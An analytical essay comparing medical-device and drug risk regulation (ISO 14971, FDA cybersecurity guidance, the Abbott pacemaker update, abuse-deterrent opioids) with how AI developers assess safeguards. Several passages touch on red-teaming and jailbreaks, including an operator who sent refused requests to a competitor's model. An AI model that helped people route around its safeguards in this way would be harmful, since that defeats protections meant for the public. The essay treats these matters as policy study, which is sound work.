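Before analysing the risks, the manufacturer writes a plan that includes its criteria for accepting them. The plan also has to cover risks whose probability nobody can estimate, and explain how the manufacturer will judge all the remaining risks together.

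Engineers often split the probability of harm in two:

P = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the chance that the hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the chance that it then leads to harm. If the fault gave one patient in 10,000 an overdose each year and one overdose in 20 caused serious injury, the yearly risk of serious injury would be 1 in 200,000 per patient. The split is useful because some controls, such as better software, lower P₁, while others, such as an alarm that wakes the patient, lower P₂.

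If the plan allows at most 1 in a million for an injury this serious, the manufacturer has to reduce the risk and consider controls in a set order. Safe design comes first, such as a reservoir too small to hold a fatal dose. Protective measures come next, such as an automatic cut-off. Information comes last, because a warning works only if someone reads and follows it. A cut-off that stops 19 out of 20 overdoses would reduce the risk to 1 in 4 million. The manufacturer also has to check whether the control creates new risks, since a cut-off that triggers too easily could leave a patient without insulin.

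If a risk still exceeds the criterion and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer can carry out a benefit-risk analysis to see whether the medical benefits outweigh that risk. If they don't, the manufacturer has to change the device or its intended use, or abandon the device. Only benefits to a patient's health, patient care or public health count under ISO's definition, so a manufacturer can't offset a risk to patients with its own revenue.

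Outsourced Pharma (2021), a trade publication, notes that the standard requires this analysis only for individual risks that fail the criterion, although regulators may ask for more. But every device needs an evaluation of its overall residual risk. *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that several small risks can add up to an unexpectedly big one. If a device had 50 independent hazards, each just under the limit of 1 in a million, the total risk of serious injury would be about 1 in 20,000. The limit for the total risk can differ from the limit for each hazard, and the manufacturer can compare the device with similar products already on the market.

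Before release, the manufacturer checks whether it has carried out its plan. Afterwards, it collects information from production and use, and must reopen the analysis if a new hazard appears or a risk turns out to be higher than it estimated.

### The file and the people who approve it

The risk management file has to let a reader trace each hazard through to the final decision. For the invented pump, one line of it might contain:

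| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situation | Software fault delivers too much insulin during sleep |
| Estimated risk | Serious injury to 1 patient in 200,000 a year |
| Criterion in the plan | At most 1 in a million |
| Control, with test results | Cut-off that stops 19 out of 20 overdoses |
| Residual risk | 1 in 4 million |
| New risk from the control | Cut-off triggers wrongly and the patient gets no insulin |

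The file also holds the plan, the judgement on overall residual risk and a report on the pre-release review. Senior managers set the policy for setting the criteria and must provide competent staff. The plan names the people with authority to carry out the review, but they can all work for the manufacturer. Independent scrutiny comes from the law. In the EU, a certifier known as a notified body examines the documents for most devices above the lowest risk class. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews riskier devices before sale and can inspect the manufacturer's records.

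When nobody can estimate a probability, the manufacturer still has to list the possible consequences and decide what to do about them. The conventional approach in such cases is to use a reasonable worst-case estimate or set the probability to one, according to the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016). ISO's companion guide to applying the standard, *Medical devices* (ISO/TR 24971, 2020), has an annex on security risks.

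Setting the probability to one means judging risk by severity alone. This cautious approach pushes engineers to design the hazard out, but also makes every potentially fatal weakness look equally urgent. A pump that anybody could reprogram over the internet would get the same rating as one that an attacker would have to open with a screwdriver.

### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. If the rule were instead a fixed ceiling of 1 in a million, the pump's manufacturer could stop reducing the risk once it reached 1 in 4 million. The EU rule would still require the manufacturer to add a second sensor that halved the remaining risk, unless the sensor made the pump worse for patients, for example by draining the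 battery.

The EU rule can also be more lenient than the ceiling. A device with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would exceed the ceiling, but the EU could still allow it if nobody could make it safer and patients badly needed it.

As a second test, the Regulation requires the remaining risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits, taking account of the current state of the art. A manufacturer that has tried everything to reduce risk can therefore still fail, which partly answers the objection that the first test measures only effort.

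Taken literally, the rule would require a company to make a very expensive improvement even if it prevented only one injury in a century. Older editions of ISO 14971 discussed reducing risk as far as was "reasonably practicable", which left room for economic arguments. Europe's version of the standard listed this among its conflicts with EU law. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* attributes much of the difference between the standard and the law to an annex that the 2019 edition removed. Removing the annex made the texts compatible, but it didn't settle how much a company should spend to reduce a very small risk.

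### How the FDA weighs and publishes its reasons

For the riskiest devices, the FDA has to find reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before a company can sell them. Under its guidance, reviewers consider the type and size of the benefit, how likely a patient is to experience it and how long it lasts. They also consider the severity, number and rate of harmful events, how long the harm lasts and, for a diagnostic test, what happens after a wrong result.

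Reviewers then consider how uncertain the evidence is, what other treatments exist, how much risk patients say they would accept, and whether training or restrictions could reduce the harm. The guidance sets no numerical weights for these factors. Reviewers can therefore approve a heart pump for people who would otherwise die within weeks, even with a complication rate that would rule out a device for mild back pain. The FDA can also accept more uncertainty when patients have few alternatives, and require further studies after approval.

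The reviewer answers a series of questions about these factors on a worksheet, then concludes whether the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. Two reviewers may still disagree, but the worksheet makes it easier to find where. For example, one might doubt the size of the benefit while the other worries about a rare complication.

When the FDA approves a device by this route, it publishes a Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data. The summary covers the device's intended use, alternatives to it, possible adverse effects, laboratory and clinical studies, and the agency's reasons for approval. The manufacturer's full risk file stays confidential, so outsiders can read why the FDA accepted the risk but must trust that it checked the details. The FDA's drug reviewers present their comparisons in a similar way.

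Most devices instead reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and the public summary is usually much shorter. A mistake about the older device can carry over to the new one, just as a mistake in an existing Safeguards Report can carry over when OpenAI reuses it.

Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality system rule has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for how device companies organise their work. The FDA considers the requirements substantially similar to the old ones, so the change didn't set a new level of acceptable risk. It extended risk management beyond design to activities such as purchasing and complaint handling, and ended an exemption that kept internal audits and management reviews out of routine FDA inspections. An inspector can now compare what managers were told about a risk with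 what the company wrote in its file. ISO 13485 refers to ISO 14971 for more on risk management but doesn't make it compulsory.

### When the harm comes from an attacker

Since pacemakers and pumps gained radio links and network connections, device makers have had to consider whether somebody wants to attack a device. They cannot find this out by testing, the way they can find out how often a battery fails.

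In its 2016 guidance, the FDA accepts that the probability of an attack is often very difficult to estimate. It suggests scoring exploitability instead, which is how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness. One common tool, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a weakness by whether the attacker has to touch the device or can reach it through a network, how complicated the attack is, whether it needs a password or a user's cooperation, and whether working attack code already exists.

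Exploitability is close to what AI developers measure when they test misuse effort, and neither measure accounts for whether anyone intends to exploit the weakness. A weakness that only a skilled person could exploit therefore scores lower than an easy one that nobody cares about, even if a skilled person is already planning to exploit it.

The manufacturer then rates how badly a patient could be hurt, on a scale such as ISO's five levels from negligible (temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death). A table called a risk matrix combines the two ratings. Even in borderline cases, the manufacturer has to decide whether the risk is controlled, meaning that the residual risk is acceptable, or uncontrolled, meaning that it isn't.

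These definitions are circular, much like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". The FDA makes them more useful by giving examples that manufacturers can compare with their own devices. In two of them, a device has an unused communication port left open. In the first, the design stops anyone from installing new software remotely, so an attacker would need physical access, and the risk is controlled. In the second, nothing prevents an attacker from installing software that could make the device unsafe, so the risk is uncontrolled, even though no patient has been hurt.

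The guidance covers only harm to patients' health. The National Law Review points out that the final version specifies that a loss of confidential information doesn't count as patient harm. A weakness that exposed thousands of medical records could therefore be a controlled risk, though privacy law might treat it differently.

### Thirty days to warn, sixty to repair

The answer has practical consequences. If the risk is controlled, the manufacturer can usually fix the weakness in a routine update without reporting it separately. If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer should fix it as quickly as possible and normally has to report the fix to the FDA, which doesn't intend to enforce that reporting duty if all of these conditions hold:

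- Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event connected with the weakness.
- Within 30 days of learning of it, the manufacturer tells customers, identifies temporary protections and plans a repair.
- Within 60 days of learning of it, the manufacturer tests the repair and distributes it.
- The manufacturer actively takes part in an organisation through which companies share information about security threats, and sends it the customer notices.

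The 30 and 60 days are conditions for an exemption from reporting. A manufacturer that needs 90 days loses the exemption and has to report, but it doesn't automatically break the law. The guidance isn't binding, though leaving an uncontrolled risk unrepaired can put the device in violation of US law. I think this arrangement is clever because it rewards speed and cooperation while recognizing that engineers can't repair every device in two months.

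In another FDA example, a manufacturer has no software fix ready. Within 30 days it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, which temporarily brings the risk under control. It decides that disconnection won't work in the long term and distributes a repair within 60 days.

Both periods start when the manufacturer learns of the weakness, so they don't limit how long an attacker might have used it before then. The FDA therefore also recommends watching outside sources of security information, giving researchers a way to report flaws, and building devices that preserve evidence of an attack. It acknowledges that a device may be unable to detect an attack by itself.

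Makers of high-risk devices should also describe these changes in their annual reports to the FDA. A report should explain how the company learned of the weakness, whether it judged the risk controlled, what it changed and why. It should also include every notice sent to customers and the basis for any decision that a change needed no separate submission.

The periods haven't changed since 2016. As of September 2026, the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page still listed the 2016 document as its guidance on devices already in use. The agency issued new guidance for devices awaiting clearance or approval in February 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes the new guidance as a supplement to the 2016 document.

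Congress has added binding duties, which took effect in March 2023. According to 24x7, a magazine for people who maintain medical equipment, manufacturers must submit a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after release. The law also requires them to repair, as soon as possible, critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks, but it doesn't specify a number of days.

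### The 2017 pacemaker update

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that profits when share prices fall, published a report alleging security flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. St. Jude disputed the claims and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). Muddy Waters had a financial reason to exaggerate, but the FDA later confirmed that the devices had weaknesses.

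In January 2017 the FDA assessed a software patch for the bedside monitor that communicates with the implants, and concluded that the health benefits of continuing to use the device outweighed the cybersecurity risks (quoted in Mondaq). Abbott, which bought St. Jude that month, then prepared an update for the pacemakers. The FDA approved it on 23 August, about a year after the first public report.

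Weaknesses in several Abbott pacemakers could let an attacker drain the battery or change the pacing. According to *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the attacker would need to be highly skilled and near the patient. Researchers had demonstrated an attack in public, but its code wasn't publicly available. The most serious weakness scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

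The repair had risks of its own. A clinician had to install it in person, which took about three minutes, while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) lists how often earlier St. Jude updates had gone wrong. Applying those rates to all 465,000 affected devices in the United States gives a rough idea of the scale:

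| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number in 465,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, old software reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Loss of programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| Loss of diagnostic data | None reported | Unknown |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | About 14 |

The FDA knew of no patient who had been harmed by an attack. If losing all function is as dangerous as a successful attack, and milder malfunctions are ignored, the update would be worthwhile for an average patient only if the chance of a successful attack during the device's remaining life was above 3 in 100,000. That equals about 14 successful attacks among all the patients. Nobody had data to estimate the actual number, though 14 might seem high because an attacker had to get close to each victim.

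The advice to doctors fits this calculation. A failed update is most dangerous for patients who depend on their pacemaker for every heartbeat, so the FDA suggested considering updating them at a clinic that could provide temporary pacing and a replacement device. If such a clinic could rescue nine out of ten patients whose pacemaker failed, the update would be worthwhile at a chance of attack above 3 in a million, or between one and two attacks in total. The FDA and Abbott advised against removing pacemakers as a precaution, since surgery has risks too. They recommended that doctors discuss the update with each patient at the next regular visit and decide together, considering the age of the device and the patient's preferences.

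The decision left a good public record. The FDA named the affected models, the number of devices, the possible harm and the malfunction rates. CISA added the severity scores and the skill an attacker would need, and reported that an outside security firm had verified the repair. A medical advisory board at Abbott had also compared the risk of the update with the risk of an attack.

But neither document estimates how likely an attack was, so a doctor had precise figures for one side of the comparison and only a description of the other. *Striking the right balance when addressing cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, a 2018 paper by Maisel, Paulsen and colleagues at the FDA, acknowledges that clinicians can't quantify cybersecurity risks in the way they are used to.

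The case also shows a problem with the 2016 guidance, which lets a manufacturer sort weaknesses by how exploitable they are, without estimating the probability of an attack. The FDA also advises that a repair shouldn't create more risk than the original weakness, but nobody can check that without some idea of how likely an attack is.

Uptake was uneven. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. That result is reassuring about common problems, but if complete loss of function occurs in 0.003% of updates, a study would need about 100,000 updates to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. Maisel and colleagues thought some clinicians wrongly saw the threat as theoretical. Doctors who waited may also have made a reasonable choice for particular patients, as the FDA had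 asked them to do.

In April 2018 Abbott extended the security repair to its implanted defibrillators. Some older models couldn't accept the update. Doctors could switch off radio communication in these models, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*. That would block a radio attack but also stop remote monitoring, which benefits patients.

### Do risk matrices hide too much?

Critics object that risk matrices make guesses look like measurements. If each probability band covers a factor of ten, two risks in the same box can differ almost tenfold in probability, and two nearly identical risks can fall in different boxes. An engineer who thinks a probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million still has to choose one box, and a reader who sees only the box can't tell how uncertain the engineer was.

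Matrices also make it easy to score risks favourably. If the limit for a given injury is 1 in 10,000, a hazard with a probability of 3 in 10,000 fails. But a manufacturer could split it into four causes, each with a probability of 0.75 in 10,000, and all four would pass.

In April 2017 the FDA sent Abbott a warning letter about battery failures in defibrillators. When estimating the risk, the company had counted only the failures it had confirmed as short circuits and left out possible ones. The FDA concluded that this had "underestimated the occurrence of the hazardous situation" (Dworetzky, 2017, *FDA warns Abbott on heart device battery, cybersecurity issues*). A death was also missing from presentations to management and the medical advisory board, according to Fornell (2017).

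The letter also described cybersecurity problems. Abbott had not accurately included the findings of an outside assessment in its own risk assessments, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Fornell adds that the company had assessed the risk and taken action outside its normal procedure for correcting faults.

ISO 14971 doesn't require a matrix, and several of its rules guard against these problems. Setting the criteria beforehand makes it harder to change them once a result is known. Judging the overall residual risk should expose a single hazard that someone has split into four. An inspector can use the risk management file to trace a rating back to its evidence, and information from the device's use can show that the rating was wrong.

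The Abbott letter is decent evidence that these checks can work, because the FDA found the errors by comparing Abbott's records with what the company had known. But the letter came six months after the company recalled the defibrillators, too late to prevent the problem. The standard also relies on real failures to show when an estimate is wrong. Battery faults eventually cause such failures, but a bad estimate of the risk of a rare attack may go uncorrected until an attack succeeds.

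Recording a range or a break-even figure would avoid some of this false precision. For the pacemakers, Abbott could have listed the break-even figure of about 14 attacks next to the malfunction rates. Doctors still wouldn't have known how likely an attack was, but they could have seen how likely it had to be for the update to make sense.

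## How drug regulators weigh risk, including the risk of abuse

Many people abuse prescription medicines every year, so drug regulators can see what happened when companies added barriers against misuse and large numbers of people tried to get past them. AI developers lack this evidence. Drug regulators also record their decisions in a fixed format, which helps outsiders tell disputes about facts from disputes about judgement.

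### Evidence in one column, reasons in the other

The FDA can approve a new drug only if it is safe and effective for the uses on its label. Every drug can do harm, so "safe" means the benefits outweigh the risks. In 2012 Congress told the agency to make this comparison in a structured way, but did not change the criteria for approval.

The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes the structure, which is a table with four main rows and two columns. For an invented drug, it might contain:

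| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | One patient in five has to stop working; few studies follow patients beyond ten years | Serious, lasting disease |
| Current treatments | Two approved drugs, which fail in 30% of patients | Those patients need something else |
| Benefit | 60% improve, against 35% on placebo, in a six-month trial | Clear benefit, but it may not last |
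| Risk and risk management | Liver injury in 4 of 2,000 patients; the trial didn't include monthly blood tests | Serious, but blood tests should catch most cases |

The reviewer then writes an overall conclusion, which here might be to approve the drug only for patients whom the other two have failed.

Like the FDA's worksheet for devices, the table makes it easier to see where people disagree. A liver specialist might accept the four cases but object to the right-hand column, doubting that monthly tests would catch the damage in time. A statistician might object to the left-hand column, because four cases in 2,000 patients are consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 200.

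The blood tests belong on both the left and the right because the FDA counts a safety measure that hasn't been tested in a trial as a source of uncertainty. It encourages companies to include such measures in their trials, so that there is evidence they work before anyone relies on them.

As with devices, the FDA accepts more uncertainty when patients have few alternatives. It tolerates serious risks less in preventive medicines, which healthy people may take. It also asks companies to report yes-or-no outcomes in both absolute and relative terms. Anthropic could make "significantly more likely" much less vague by doing the same.

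The FDA calls the comparison of benefits and risks "a qualitative, subjective judgment" that calculations may inform but can't settle. If a company wants to combine benefits and risks in one analysis, the agency recommends specifying the method in advance, partly to reduce confirmation bias.

FDA staff include the table in their review of each application. Reviewers of biological products have used it since 2013 and reviewers of other drugs since 2015, and a 2019 template puts it in the executive summary. Officials sign these reviews, as they did before the table was introduced. For instance, Rappaport (2009) assessed a new version of the painkiller OxyContin in *Summary Review for Regulatory Action*, as director of the division responsible for such drugs.

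The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs. A consultant's report found that the FDA's benefit-risk framework explained the agency's reasoning well but that readers had trouble finding the summaries, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Benefit/Risk Framework Gets High Marks But Could Be Improved*.

### Recording numbers and dissent in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also separates evidence from judgement, but it puts more of the evidence into numbers. Its reports contain an effects table with a row for each important benefit or harm. Each row gives the unit, the result with the drug, the result in the comparison group, and a note on the strength of the evidence. For the invented drug, one row would show improvement in 60% of patients on the drug and 35% in the comparison group. Another would show liver injury in 0.2% of patients on the drug, alongside the rate on placebo.

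The table doesn't show how many improved patients would justify one liver injury. The reviewers argue that separately, when they discuss how important each effect is and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The EMA publishes the result as a European public assessment report, after removing commercial secrets. It does this for medicines it has turned down as well as those it has recommended, so readers can see what a failing application looks like.

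A committee of experts from the member states adopts the EMA's opinion. If its members can't agree, the majority decides, and those who disagree attach their reasons under their own names.

The FDA has no equivalent vote, because an official makes the decision. Disagreement appears in the specialists' separate reviews or in an appeal. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease, although her reviewers thought the evidence inadequate. One of them appealed to the commissioner, who let her decision stand. The agency published the memos from both sides, so outsiders could judge whether she had been too lenient, which they couldn't have done from a notice of approval.

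### Four kinds of evidence about abuse

Opioids relieve severe pain, but people also take them to get high. Some tamper with the pills to snort or inject the drug, which makes its effect faster and stronger. Manufacturers have responded with abuse-deterrent versions, which are harder to tamper with or less rewarding once someone has.

In 1982, the maker of the painkiller Talwin made an early attempt to deter abuse by adding a substance that blocked the high from injecting it. Abuse then fell steeply. But heroin was also getting cheaper and easier to find in the 1980s, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the new formula (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*).

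The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) sets out what a company should do to show that such a barrier works. It defines abuse-deterrent properties as ones that "meaningfully deter abuse, even if they do not fully prevent" it. There are four categories of evidence, three from before the product goes on sale and one from after:

| Category | What researchers measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
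|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | Effort needed to defeat the barrier | Resistance to the methods they tried | Other methods, and how hard people will try |
| 2. Drug levels | How fast the drug enters the blood after tampering | Whether the barrier still slows the drug | Whether people would abuse it anyway |
| 3. Human trials | How much people like the drug after tampering | Whether it is less attractive in a clinic | Behaviour outside the clinic |
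| 4. After marketing | Abuse, addiction, overdose and death | Whether harm fell | Whether the barrier was the cause |

Category 1 is the closest to red-teaming an AI model. Testers try simple methods, then more sophisticated ones, until they defeat the barrier, and they record how much effort it took. They do the same with comparable products. The FDA suggests asking people who abuse opioids how they would defeat the barrier, which is sensible because a chemist might overlook an easy trick. Still, the testers' effort is only an upper limit on what is required, since somebody else may find a quicker way.

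The results help researchers plan the next two categories. If researchers find the tampering method that releases the most drug in the laboratory, they can use it in the human studies to test the barrier at its weakest.

#### How much less people have to like it

In a Category 3 trial, people rate how much they like a drug on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Researchers compare the highest rating each person gives to an ordinary opioid with the highest rating for the new product after tampering. If C and T are the averages for the two, the company has to show that:

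C − T > δ × (C − 50)

Here δ is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the company fixes in its trial plan. If people rate the ordinary opioid at 85 and δ is 0.3, the new product has to score more than 10.5 points lower.

The company also has to allow for chance. If the measured difference is 20 points with a 95% range from 14 to 26, the product passes, because the whole range is above 10.5. With a range from 8 to 32 it fails, because although people clearly like the product less, the true difference might be too small to matter. An AI developer could use the same logic to show that a safeguard had reduced successful attacks by at least some minimum amount.

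The average difference can still be large when the new product doesn't deter most people. If 40% of people got no pleasure from it and rated it at 50, while the other 60% liked it as much as ever, the average difference would be 14 points, which is more than 10.5. The FDA therefore recommends a second analysis that looks at each participant's reduction. In one version, the company tests whether more than half of the participants had a reduction of at least δ, and this product would fail that test.

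The trial also needs to show that its participants rate a real opioid at least 15 points higher than a placebo. Otherwise, low ratings for the new product might only mean that the participants were poor judges. Red-team results need a similar check. If testers can't get past safeguards that others have already broken, their failure on a new model is little evidence that its safeguards work.

#### A standard that rises with the market

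The FDA doesn't set a threshold for how large an abuse-deterrent opioid's effect must be to count as meaningful, either in trials or once the drug is on the market. It expects products to improve, so a reduction in abuse that is impressive one year may not be a few years later. Companies should compare a new product with approved abuse-deterrent versions of the same opioid. If the new one is easier to tamper with, it may not qualify for a label claim that it deters abuse.

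This approach is the reverse of a marginal-risk rule for AI models, because a well-protected product already on the market makes the next claim harder to justify. Its weakness is that nobody knows in advance what will pass.

The FDA applies similar thinking to generics, the cheaper copies of branded drugs. It warns that people may seek out a generic if it is less abuse-deterrent than the original. That would limit the usefulness of a barrier on the best-known brand.

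Barriers to abuse also make treatment harder for some legitimate patients. Some people in hospice care can't swallow a whole tablet, so the FDA wants opioids without abuse-deterrent properties to remain available in some settings. Like AI filters that block biologists, these barriers do the most harm to people whose legitimate needs look like misuse.

### What a label may claim

The wording of a label depends on the evidence. For a product with only laboratory data, the FDA's sample text describes properties "expected to deter intravenous abuse" and warns that people can still abuse the product in other ways. Claims based on any of the first three categories of evidence should also carry a statement that these studies may not fully predict abuse once the drug is on sale. A company can claim that the product has reduced abuse only if it has evidence collected after the drug went on sale.

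AI developers could easily adopt this distinction between "expected to deter" and "reduced". Nearly everything they publish about biological safeguards is evidence that the safeguards can be expected to deter misuse.

Labels also name the routes of abuse that the barrier covers, such as injection, and the ones it doesn't. They describe the human studies in more detail than the laboratory tests, which they cover only in general terms because a full account would show people how to defeat the barrier. The FDA may require a new label if people learn to overcome the barrier or if later data don't confirm that abuse has fallen.

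Even careful wording can give the wrong impression. Michael Sprintz, a pain and addiction specialist who took part in a 2020 FDA advisory meeting, worried that abuse-deterrent products give doctors "a false sense of security". According to The Hospitalist (2020), some advisers wanted to replace the term "abuse-deterrent" with one that describes the tablet's physical resistance. That would be more accurate, because laboratory tests measure physical resistance.

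### What happened after OxyContin changed

OxyContin is the best test of whether a barrier reduces harm, because its abuse-deterrent version was the first of the new abuse-deterrent opioids and the most widely used. Purdue Pharma had sold the original since the 1990s, and the FDA approved the new version in April 2010. According to *Protocol*, a published plan for a study of overdoses, Purdue began selling the new version that August, and in April 2013 the FDA allowed Purdue to claim on the label that it was expected to reduce snorting and injecting.

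DiMario and colleagues studied more than 80 internal documents and concluded that Purdue first pursued an abuse-deterrent version of its tablets to protect its patents and keep generic competitors out. After Purdue won a patent case in 2006, it slowed the work until 2009. This suggests that safety concerns alone wouldn't have produced the new tablets as soon. It doesn't show that they were ineffective, but it is a good reason to want evidence from somebody other than the manufacturer.

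As a condition of approval, the FDA required Purdue to study whether the change had actually reduced abuse and its consequences, including overdose and death. Ten years after the approval, the agency asked two committees of outside advisers to discuss four such studies. The agenda, the FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020), shows that FDA staff presented their own reviews of the studies after Purdue's presentation. The results, as The Hospitalist reports them, were:

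| Source of data | Size | Result for new OxyContin | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assessed for drug problems | 66,897 assessments | Snorting and injecting fell by up to 52% against other opioids | Main reason for the advisers' favourable vote |
| Calls to poison centres | 308,465 calls | Calls about intentional exposure fell by up to 28% | FDA: unclear whether the new tablets were the cause |
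| People entering treatment | 63,528 people | Abuse fell by up to 27% against other opioids | FDA: mixed and not compelling |
| Insurance claims | 297,836 OxyContin patients and 659,673 others | No evidence of an effect on overdoses | No support for a claim about overdoses |

The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablets had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting, but few rated the evidence as better than moderate. Only two thought the tablets had reduced abuse of OxyContin overall, and only one thought they had reduced overdoses. The FDA also found less abuse by routes other than swallowing but thought the effect on overdoses and the net benefit to public health were unclear, according to Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse*.

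One reason for the difference is that the barrier has no effect on people who swallow the tablets whole, which is the most common form of opioid abuse. Wolfe's testimony to the advisers, *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems* (2020), treated people who abuse opioids without regularly tampering with them as a separate group. Even a perfect barrier against tampering would not help that group. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* makes the same point about Canada, where it reports that most opioid deaths didn't involve snorting or injecting a product meant for swallowing. It also cites evidence that deaths linked to long-acting oxycodone fell after the change. Both findings can be true, because deaths from one product can fall while total deaths don't.

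The other difficulty is working out what would have happened without the new tablets. Around 2010, governments were cracking down on clinics that sold prescriptions freely, more treatment centres were opening, and doctors were changing how they prescribed. To allow for this, researchers compare OxyContin with other opioids. Suppose abuse of OxyContin fell from 100 cases to 40 while abuse of similar drugs fell from 100 to 80. If OxyContin had followed the other drugs, it would have had 80 cases instead of 40, so the estimated effect of the new tablets is a 50% reduction, not 60%.

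But this method overstates the barrier's effect if people switch from OxyContin to the comparison drugs. If abuse of those drugs would have fallen to 70 without the switching, the true reduction was about 43%. The switching is also a side effect that a regulator should worry about. Some advisers noted that the new tablets arrived as more people were moving to heroin, but recognised that it would be hard to prove that the tablets caused the move.

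The FDA had ten years and hundreds of thousands of records, and its advisers still couldn't establish whether the barrier had saved lives. An AI developer will have far less evidence, because serious biological misuse is rare and mostly hidden. It may learn that its filters reduced successful jailbreaks but never find out whether they prevented an attack.

### How Opana ER's barrier moved abuse to the needle

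The barrier to tampering in Opana ER appears to have made things worse. Endo Pharmaceuticals had sold this long-acting opioid since 2006 and in 2012 introduced a version meant to resist tampering. According to FDA slides (2017), Endo applied in February 2013 to describe the product as abuse-deterrent on its label, but the FDA refused because the data were insufficient. Endo tried again in January 2016 with a narrower claim about snorting, but by then the agency had reports of serious illness among people who injected the drug. Endo withdrew the application that August.

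The drug stayed on sale throughout. Refusing a claim on the label didn't remove the barrier from the new tablets, so they could still change how people abused the drug.

The FDA then reviewed data collected after the product went on sale and found that users had shifted significantly from snorting to injecting. RAPS's *FDA Calls to Remove Endo Opioid From US Market* reports that injection of the new version was associated with a serious outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C and with cases of a serious blood disorder. The HIV outbreak was the largest in Indiana's history, and Woodcock blamed it on the new coating's "dangerous unintended consequences", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA requests first opioid removal from market after abuse sparks HIV outbreak*.

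In March 2017 outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the new Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. On 8 June the FDA (2017) asked Endo to stop selling it, the first time the agency had sought to remove an opioid painkiller because of abuse. The agency was prepared to withdraw its approval if Endo refused, but Endo agreed the following month.

The agency had warned of this kind of failure in its 2015 guidance, when the new Opana ER had been on the market for about three years. It wrote that a barrier against snorting but not injecting could push people towards injection, which spreads infections.

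A barrier can reduce abuse and still increase harm. Suppose that 1,000 people snort a drug and that a new coating makes 600 of them stop snorting it. Of those, 500 give up the drug and 100 start injecting it, which is ten times as harmful. If each person who snorts the drug counts as 1 unit of harm, total harm rises from 1,000 units to 1,400, with 400 from those who still snort and 1,000 from those who inject. Harm has risen by 40% even though half as many people abuse the drug.

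In general, if a share s of the people whom a barrier stops switch to something k times as harmful, the barrier reduces harm only if:

s × k < 1

If injecting is ten times as harmful as the abuse the coating prevents, the coating does more harm than good once more than one in ten of the people it stops switch to injecting. Tests of the coating can't show whether this is the case, because the share of people who switch and the relative harm of injecting are not properties of the tablet.

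For an AI model, k will often be below 1, because an attacker who gives up on a well-protected model may have to use a less capable one. The safeguard then still helps, though less than its test results suggest. But k could be higher if the other model is just as capable and nobody monitors it, since the attacker also becomes harder to catch. The operator of the chikungunya platform switched models in this way, sending refused requests to a competitor's model. To estimate the benefit of blocking someone, a developer has to consider what that person will use instead.

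### Harm to people who never had a prescription

Scott Gottlieb, the FDA's commissioner, promised to act when an opioid's risks outweigh its benefits for patients and also "in regard to its potential for misuse and abuse", in a statement quoted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Requests Removal of Opana ER for Risks Related To Abuse*. This standard includes harm to the people who caught HIV from injecting Opana ER, many of whom were not the patients the drug was meant for. Their infections might not count if the FDA considered only whether a drug is safe for the uses on its label.

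A month later the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, recommended making this a regular part of opioid decisions. Their FDA-commissioned report, *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), advised the agency to consider effects on families and communities as well as patients. These include effects on people who take pills prescribed for somebody else and people who move from prescription opioids to heroin.

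The FDA largely accepted the principle. In 2018 Congress recognised in law that the agency may consider the risks of misuse and abuse when it assesses controlled drugs. In 2019 the FDA issued draft guidance under which it considers abuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose among "both patients and others" when it assesses an opioid painkiller. Its general guidance of 2023 extended this to all controlled drugs, though it still listed the 2019 guidance as a draft.

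The FDA hasn't said how to weigh benefits to patients against harm to other people. Suppose an opioid gives 50,000 patients better pain relief, and each year ten patients and 40 other people die from overdoses of it. The FDA would now count 50 deaths instead of ten. But the guidance doesn't say how many patients must get better pain relief to outweigh the death of someone who isn't a patient, so two reviewers could agree on every figure and still reach opposite conclusions.

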